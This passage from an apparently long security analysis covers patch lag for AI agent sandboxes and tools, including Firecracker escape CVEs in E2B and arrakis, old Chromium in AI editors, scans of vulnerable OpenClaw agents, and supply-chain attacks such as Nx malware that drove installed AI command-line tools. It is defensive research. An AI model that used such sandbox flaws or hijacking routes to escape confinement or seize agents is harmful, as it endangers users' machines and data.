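| arrakis | 471 days | CVE-2026-45782, a possible escape | 7 days |
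| E2B, self-hosted | 399 days | CVE-2026-5747, a possible escape | 44 days |

The researchers describe the delay in products as orders of magnitude longer than in engines, but they compare the age of a pinned version with the time from a notice to a fix. Patch lag is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a large difference. Engine developers nearly always had a fix ready on the day of the notice, while two of the products still lacked one weeks or months later. An old pinned version also misses fixes that never received a CVE, so the table probably understates what arrakis's users lacked.

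The 399 days for E2B can't be right. Andronchik and Lokhmakov date the pin to 17 April 2025, but the pinned build is based on Firecracker 1.14.1, which did not exist then. Even version 1.14.0 came out in December 2025. According to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.0*, that version fixed a problem that began with Linux 6.17, a kernel released that September. So the pin was less than six months old when the researchers checked it. The April date may belong to an earlier version of the same setting.

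The researchers could not tell whether E2B's pinned build had the fix for CVE-2026-1386, a flaw that could let a user overwrite files on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) lists 1.14.1 as one of the two versions that fixed it. If the build is version 1.14.1, as its name indicates, E2B's self-hosted default already had the fix.

### CVE-2026-5747, from discovery to default

The 44-day figure for E2B doesn't depend on the disputed date, because the count starts at the release of a later fix, for CVE-2026-5747. That flaw is a good example of AI speeding up the discovery of flaws without speeding up the adoption of fixes.

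Anthropic found the flaw with its Claude models, as its disclosure ledger records, and reported it privately to AWS. The flaw was an out-of-bounds write in one of the two ways Firecracker can connect a virtual machine to its virtual devices. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) says that someone with full control inside the virtual machine could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host.

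The public part of the process took less than a day. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), the official CVE record, shows that AWS reserved the CVE number on the afternoon of 7 April 2026 and published the record under nine hours later. AWS announced the flaw that day, with fixes in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1, and asked anyone who maintained a modified copy to add the fix.

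E2B maintains such a copy. It published new builds on 13 and 18 May, both still based on 1.14.1. The second fixed a fault in saving and restoring virtual machines. The study found no published description of what the first changed, but states that neither build contained the fix for CVE-2026-5747. The default for people who host E2B themselves still pointed to the older build on 21 May.

Anyone who relied on the release notes could have missed how important the update was. NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.4* describes stricter rules for setting up virtual devices but doesn't mention a CVE, and it has "#XXXX" where the number of the code change should be. An experienced attacker could still have learned a good deal from it, because it describes in detail which operations Firecracker now rejects.

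But running the flawed version didn't necessarily expose E2B's users. The flaw affects only the newer way of connecting devices, which an operator has to switch on, and AWS recommends returning to Firecracker's default method as a workaround. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't mention this condition or check which method E2B uses, so their evidence shows that E2B lacked the fix but not that an agent could escape the sandbox. Exploiting the flaw also requires full control inside the virtual machine, but this is a weaker protection because some sandboxes, including arrakis and microsandbox, give the agent that control by default.

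This flaw first appeared in Firecracker 1.13.0, so a product pinned to an older version would have avoided it. The risk of new flaws is sometimes a reason to delay an update that only adds features, but it is a poor reason to skip security fixes, because an old version keeps all the flaws that researchers have since made public.

It is hard to tell from E2B's announcements whether its default Firecracker version has changed since May. Firecracker released version 1.16.0 in June (NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.16.0* lists its new features). E2B's *Changelog* (2026) has four entries between 14 July and 3 August, which all mention security patches for dependencies and base images but don't give a Firecracker version. There also doesn't seem to be a published update on the version that arrakis pins.

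People who host E2B themselves can check the pinned version and override it. Customers of its cloud service can't see the version, so they can't tell whether the service received the fix on the first day or still lacks it. Open code let both users and attackers see the delay in the self-hosted product, but someone still had to change the pin to apply the fix.

### Old open components in closed products

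Closed products often contain open engines too, and their users depend on the vendor just as E2B's cloud customers do. AWS runs Firecracker inside its own services and stated that neither CVE-2026-1386 nor CVE-2026-5747 affected them. It said the first didn't because AWS restricts access to the folder an attacker would need. This is plausible, and AWS knows the engine well, but customers can't inspect the configuration.

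Outsiders could check for old engines in coding editors. Cursor and Windsurf are closed editors based on the open code of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Visual Studio Code uses Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, and Electron contains the Chromium browser engine. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron and then the editor's own release process before it reaches a programmer.

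In October 2025 the security company OX Security reported that the current versions of both editors contained an old Chromium with at least 94 known flaws that Google had already fixed. Its researchers used one of these flaws, fixed in July, to crash Cursor, which is much less serious than taking control of the machine. The old Chromium matters because these editors display material from outside sources, and Chromium's sandbox is one of the barriers between that material and the user's files. However, Chromium does not confine the agent's commands, and many of the 94 flaws may be hard to reach from inside an editor.

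Keeping the editors' source private did little to hide this problem. Anyone with a copy of an editor can find out which Chromium version it contains and check which of Google's public fixes that version lacks. Attackers therefore had most of the information they would get from an open product. Users had to wait for the vendor to update the engine because they couldn't simply replace it themselves, as an operator of an open sandbox can.

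## How long users run vulnerable agent versions

After a product adopts a fix, its users remain at risk until they install the new version. Some agents update themselves and others leave it to the user, so two products that ship a fix on the same day can protect their users at very different speeds.

### The curve of users who have not updated

Suppose a developer releases a fix on day 0, and let S(t) be the share of machines that still run the flawed version t days later. If each remaining user is equally likely to update on any given day, the share halves at regular intervals. With a half-life of h days,

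S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If attacks begin on day a, owners who update before then have no exposure window. The average window over all machines is the area under the curve from day a onwards:

E = ∫ 2^(−t/h) dt, from t = a to infinity, = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−a/h),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The table gives three invented examples.

| Half-life | Attacks begin | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 1 | 19 days |
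| 2 days | Day 1 | 2 days |
| 14 days | Day 28 | 5 days |

If half of the users still on a vulnerable version update every 14 days and attacks start on day 1, users are exposed to attacks for more than 14 days on average, because the slowest users raise the average. Delaying attacks by four weeks cuts the average to 5 days, but fast updates result in less exposure than that even when attacks start on day 1.

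If attackers find the flaw before the developer does, as in many of the cases Mandiant investigated, every machine is also exposed in the days before the fix. Attacks that began a week before the fix would raise the average exposure to about 27 days with the slow half-life and 10 days with the fast one.

Some people never update, which a single half-life can't represent. Suppose 10 per cent of users keep the flawed version indefinitely and the rest have a half-life of 14 days. If attacks start on day 1, the average machine is exposed for about 54 days in the first year, and the 10 per cent who never update account for 36 of those days. The developer would reduce exposure more by getting those users to update than by speeding up everyone else.

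### Scans of OpenClaw after the January fix

OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253 is the best-documented chance so far to see how quickly an agent's users update. The flaw let an attacker take control of an agent if its user opened a malicious link. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January 2026, and the first public description followed on 3 February.

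The security company SecurityScorecard then searched the internet for publicly reachable OpenClaw control panels. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that it found them at 28,663 addresses and judged 12,812 instances open to takeover, which is 45 per cent of the number of addresses. But SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) says 63 per cent of deployments were "classified as exploitable". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* repeats the 63 per cent figure without defining it.

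The 63 per cent figure doesn't follow from any of the published totals. The 12,812 instances are 32 per cent of the 40,214 that SecurityScorecard eventually counted (one address can host several instances) and 55 per cent of the 23,505 that showed an active control panel. Perhaps the 63 per cent includes other weaknesses, but without a definition it can't be used to measure how many users had installed the fix.

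Far more than 45 per cent of the instances may have lacked the fix. The project has changed its name twice, and 78 per cent of the instances still used the older names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review that disputes several of the company's other claims, argues that versions with those names predate the fix.

SecurityScorecard published its report on 9 February, 11 days after the fix. If all instances were vulnerable when the fix came out, and 45 per cent still were on 9 February, the half-life would be about 9 days. It would be 17 days if 63 per cent were still vulnerable, and 31 days if 78 per cent were. One scan is therefore consistent with half-lives that differ by a factor of more than three, and all three would be wrong if many of the instances were new.

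Many of them were probably new. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports a refreshed count of 42,900 addresses and 15,200 vulnerable instances. The vulnerable share had fallen from 45 to 35 per cent, which matches the 35.4 per cent in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, but the number of vulnerable instances had risen by about 2,400. The share could have fallen this much without anyone updating if about one in six of the newly found addresses was vulnerable. SecurityScorecard notes that its counts for a flaw usually shrink after the first scan, whereas its OpenClaw counts grew as more people adopted the software.

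### Why the counts differ so much

Other companies counted reachable OpenClaw instances at about the same time, and their totals vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages with the project's two older names in the title. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, searched for all three names. It described every instance it found as vulnerable, but it identified them by page title, which doesn't give the version. It also treated the older names as separate forks of OpenClaw, but Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that they are earlier names of the same project.

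Two counts of OpenClaw instances from late March differ by a factor of about eight, though both rely on Censys data. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives the number that responded to probes on 31 March. The other count comes from a live check by Etay Maor of Cato Networks, quoted in a VentureBeat interview that Claw Times reposted. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* reports figures that the security company Cyera gave in May, taken from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices.

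| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Reachable instances |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | About 17,500 |
| 9 February | Techzine | 40,214 |
| Late March | Claw Times | Nearly 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| May, Shodan | VPNCentral | About 65,000 |
| May, ZoomEye | VPNCentral | About 180,000 |

These numbers don't show a reliable trend over time, because a change of search method can alter the total more than months of growth or updates. SecurityScorecard's total rose from 24,034 to 40,214 during its investigation, when it began searching for the project's icon as well as page titles. CyberDesserts describes a sharp fall since February, although its count is higher than any of the February counts above.

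Some reports added the two May figures to get 245,000. Shodan and ZoomEye scan the same internet, so many machines will appear in both. The combined total would be 180,000 if ZoomEye had found every machine Shodan found, and 245,000 only if they had found none in common. Even 180,000 may be too high, because a search engine can list one machine several times or keep listing one that has gone offline. VPNCentral itself warns that the sum is not a confirmed number of servers.

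Mixing sources can also produce misleading percentages. In August, Li and colleagues repeated figures of more than 500,000 reachable instances and more than 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly. The two figures probably describe different groups of machines, because the 15,000 is close to SecurityScorecard's count from February, when the company knew of 42,900 addresses. Dividing one by the other gives 3 per cent, but this is probably not the true share of vulnerable instances.

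According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, most of the reachable instances that Censys found still required an access token, so an attacker who could reach one could not necessarily get in.

### The installations that scans miss

CVE-2026-25253 also affected OpenClaw on an ordinary laptop with no connection open to the outside world. The attack worked through the user's own browser, which can reach programs on the same machine. Internet scans can't see these installations, and there may be a lot of them, because OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default when people install it directly. (SecurityScorecard reported the opposite default. The review of its findings explains that this applies to the project's container set-up.)

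Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it found, and 98.6 per cent belonged to hosting or cloud companies, so the scans mostly cover people who run OpenClaw on rented servers. They may update more promptly than people who run it on a laptop, or they may set up the server once and forget about it.

Scans can also undercount vulnerable machines. If an owner reads about the danger and blocks outside access without updating, the next scan misses the machine even though it still runs the flawed version. Blocking outside access stops many attacks, but not those that arrive through the browser.

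Plotting a proper curve would require tracking the same installations over time and recording their versions. For a while, outsiders could have attempted this for OpenClaw's public servers, because the control panel revealed its version number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) lists this disclosure as a flaw, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.31. The fix makes it harder for attackers to identify old versions and for researchers to measure patch lag.

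### Following the same servers for a year

Nobody appears to have published a curve of this kind for any agent. The closest is for Ollama, a program that lets people run AI models on their own machines. Ollama isn't an agent, but like OpenClaw it is open-source, new and popular, and many people expose it to the internet with little protection. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for Ollama servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded which version each one reported.

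Hardly anyone updated a vulnerable server during the study. The researchers followed individual addresses and found that, across five fixes, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of those on a flawed version had moved to a repaired one by the end. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared. Over two months, the share of servers too old to have the fix for one authentication flaw fell from 61 to 41 per cent, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. The half-life implied by that fall, about three and a half months, therefore doesn't measure how quickly users update.

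For each of the five fixes, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date running a version too old to include the fix. The share of servers without the fix for a serious 2024 flaw rose slightly during the year, from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, released in 2024 just before that fix.

The true rate of updating is probably higher than 2.90 per cent. If an owner updates a server and its address changes, the study counts a vanished address and a new one rather than an update. Even so, no more than about 8 per cent of the addresses that stayed online had updated. People who leave an Ollama server open to everyone are unlikely to be typical users, so the figure shouldn't be applied to programmers with a coding agent on their laptops. It does suggest that the fall in OpenClaw's share of vulnerable instances is weak evidence of how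 many owners had updated.

The other obvious source is npm's weekly download counts for each version of a package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used these counts and found that the latest version was also the most downloaded for only 540 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. But the counts don't measure how many copies of a version are in use. An automated build system may download the same old version hundreds of times a day, while a laptop owner downloads it once and uses it for a year. The counts also exclude people who installed Claude Code with Anthropic's standalone installer.

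Anthropic could probably measure the curve for Claude Code, because the program contacts the company's servers to use its models. A published curve for even one flaw would be better evidence than all the OpenClaw scans.

### Who installs the update

Claude Code updates itself by default. Anthropic announced the symbolic-link flaw CVE-2026-39861 on 21 April 2026. In its notice, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic said that users with standard automatic updates already had the fix, and told those who update by hand to install the latest version. The fix was in version 2.1.64, which was at least three weeks old by then, since the later version 2.1.88 had come out on 30 March.

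When a flaw is announced this late, the number of machines still vulnerable depends heavily on the update method. After 22 days, about 1 machine in 2,000 would still run the flawed version if the half-life were 2 days, compared with a third of machines if it were 14 days. These half-lives are invented, but the advantage of automatic updates is clear.

OpenClaw's users mostly have to install fixes themselves. According to Claw Times, it has no system for updating many installations at once, so administrators must update each one manually. With a hosted agent, the provider installs the fix, so the half-life of vulnerable versions is close to zero.

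Forks add another delay, because their developers have to adopt the fix before users can install it. If that takes 10 days, attacks begin on day 1, and users update with a half-life of 14 days once the fix is available to them, the fork's users are exposed for about 29 days on average, compared with 19 for users of the original program.

None of these methods requires the code to be open or closed.

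| Who installs the update | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Firefox | Claude Code with standard settings |
| The user | OpenClaw | Claude Code with automatic updates turned off |
| The provider | E2B's cloud service | Codex Web |

The formula can roughly compare the effects of openness, which mainly changes when attacks begin, and the update method, which changes the half-life. Ransbotham found that attackers started about three days sooner on open software. With a half-life of 14 days, delaying the first attack from day 1 to day 4 reduces average exposure from about 19 days to 17. If attacks still start on day 1 but the half-life is 2 days, average exposure falls to about 2 days. Ransbotham's figure is old and uncertain, but the true delay would have to be much more than three days for secrecy to reduce exposure as much as automatic updates do in this example.

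Comparing OpenClaw with Claude Code can't show how openness affects patch lag. Claude Code's users may well get fixes sooner, but its automatic updater doesn't depend on its source being closed, and OpenClaw could add one while staying open.

Earlier research on software libraries also suggests that the update method matters. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies. In 2018, Kula and colleagues found that many developers were unaware of updates or reluctant to make them, even when an advisory existed. Chinthanet and colleagues found delays at every stage as fixes spread through npm packages.

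Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects with automated update requests updated their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects without them, although developers accepted only about a third of the requests. The developers worried that updates would break their software or take work to adapt to. Developers who choose such a tool may already care more about updates, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. A program that updates itself should be faster, because an automated request still leaves the decision to a person.

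### When the update is the attack

Updating quickly can also be dangerous, because an attacker who takes over a developer's account can publish a malicious version of a program, and the people who update fastest will install it first.

Several such attacks hit developer tools in 2025 and 2026. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, they were available for four to five hours and stole passwords and access keys from thousands of developers. The malicious code also tried to search victims' machines using the AI command-line tools installed on them. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. On 31 March an attacker used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, to publish two versions that installed a remote-control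 program.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks of this kind from 2018 to 2026, which involved 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The curve of users who haven't updated can also be used to estimate how many people would install a malicious release in that time. Out of a million machines, about 44,000 would install it before its removal if the half-life were 2 days, compared with about 6,400 if it were 14 days. Faster updating reduces exposure to old flaws, but it would give this attacker about seven times as many victims.

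The University of Toronto's notice about OpenClaw recommends installing the fixed version, turning off automatic downloads from npm, and reviewing every npm package before use. All three recommendations are sensible, but users who follow the last two will take longer to receive the next fix.

Refusing all updates is not a good solution. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated how npm would have chosen package versions at different points in the past. When projects pinned the packages they used directly to exact versions, they had more work dealing with outdated and vulnerable code, as expected. In larger projects, pinning also increased the risk of receiving a malicious update, because of how npm chooses versions of the packages those packages depend on.

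### Waiting a few days before installing

A more popular compromise is a waiting period, often called a cooldown, in which the tool ignores new releases until they have been public for a set time. This gives people time to discover malicious releases. According to Willison, the package managers pnpm and Yarn added this option in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has applied a three-day wait by default since July 2026.

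There is fairly strong evidence that waiting keeps out known kinds of malicious release. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A three-day wait should do as well as seven, because no release with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports a similar pattern in a review of 21 incidents. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Tassio (2026), who used GitHub's advisory records to estimate how long people take to detect malicious packages, recommends waiting eight days.

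These studies cover only attacks that somebody noticed. A careful attacker could write code that does nothing suspicious for a month, and a short wait would not stop it. Attackers may also adapt if waiting becomes normal.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a further objection in its title. If people detect an attack only because early users suffer from it, those who wait depend on others to take the risk, and if everyone waited, the attack would start later. The objection is weaker when security companies scan new packages automatically, because their scans don't depend on anyone installing the package for real work. It would therefore be useful to know how often scanners detect an attack before a victim does.

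Waiting to update also delays security fixes. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues that waiting is certain to lengthen exposure to known flaws, while its benefit, avoiding a malicious release, is uncertain. Suppose attacks on an old flaw begin on day 1 and everyone waits three days before starting to update. The average exposure is then the two days from the start of the attacks to the end of the wait, plus h / ln 2, where h is the half-life, the time it takes half of the remaining users to update. With a half-life of 2 days, the wait raises average exposure from about 2 days to 5, and a seven-day wait would raise it to 9. With a half-life of 14 days, a three-day wait raises it only from 19 days to 22. Waiting therefore removes much of the advantage of automatic updates but makes little difference to users who already update slowly.

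Exempting security fixes from the wait can avoid much of this delay. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot delays ordinary updates by default but still proposes security updates immediately. But Dependabot needs an advisory to recognise a security update, and GitHub has become slow to review advisories. Skipping the wait for any release whose notes mention a security fix would be unsafe, because an attacker could claim one in the notes of a malicious release.

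Checking where a release came from is harder than waiting. pnpm has an optional setting that rejects a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier release. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day wait would have kept out. It also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing. In 14 of those cases, it had rejected a genuine security fix that a maintainer of the semver package published by hand in 2023.

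Few projects adopted waiting periods in the first months after Dependabot offered them. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, and found 135 that had adopted a wait at some point. Seven days was the most common choice. The researchers could identify a reason in 92 cases, and security was a reason in 83 of them. Many of these 83 projects were responding to a warning from a tool that checks their settings.

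These studies don't show how long users should wait before installing a new release of an agent. That depends on how often the agent's releases contain urgent fixes and how often attackers manage to publish a malicious one. Nobody seems to have measured both for any agent. An agent with access to passwords and a command line is an attractive target for a malicious release, but a flaw in its sandbox can be just as damaging.

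Claude Code's network filter was fixed without an advisory, so a company that waited three days before installing any new version from npm would have treated the fix as a routine update. Version 2.1.88 was withdrawn before the wait ended, so the company would have moved to 2.1.89 on about 3 April, three days after its release. That delay was short compared with the time the hole had been open, which was since October, but anyone could already read the fix in the public library.
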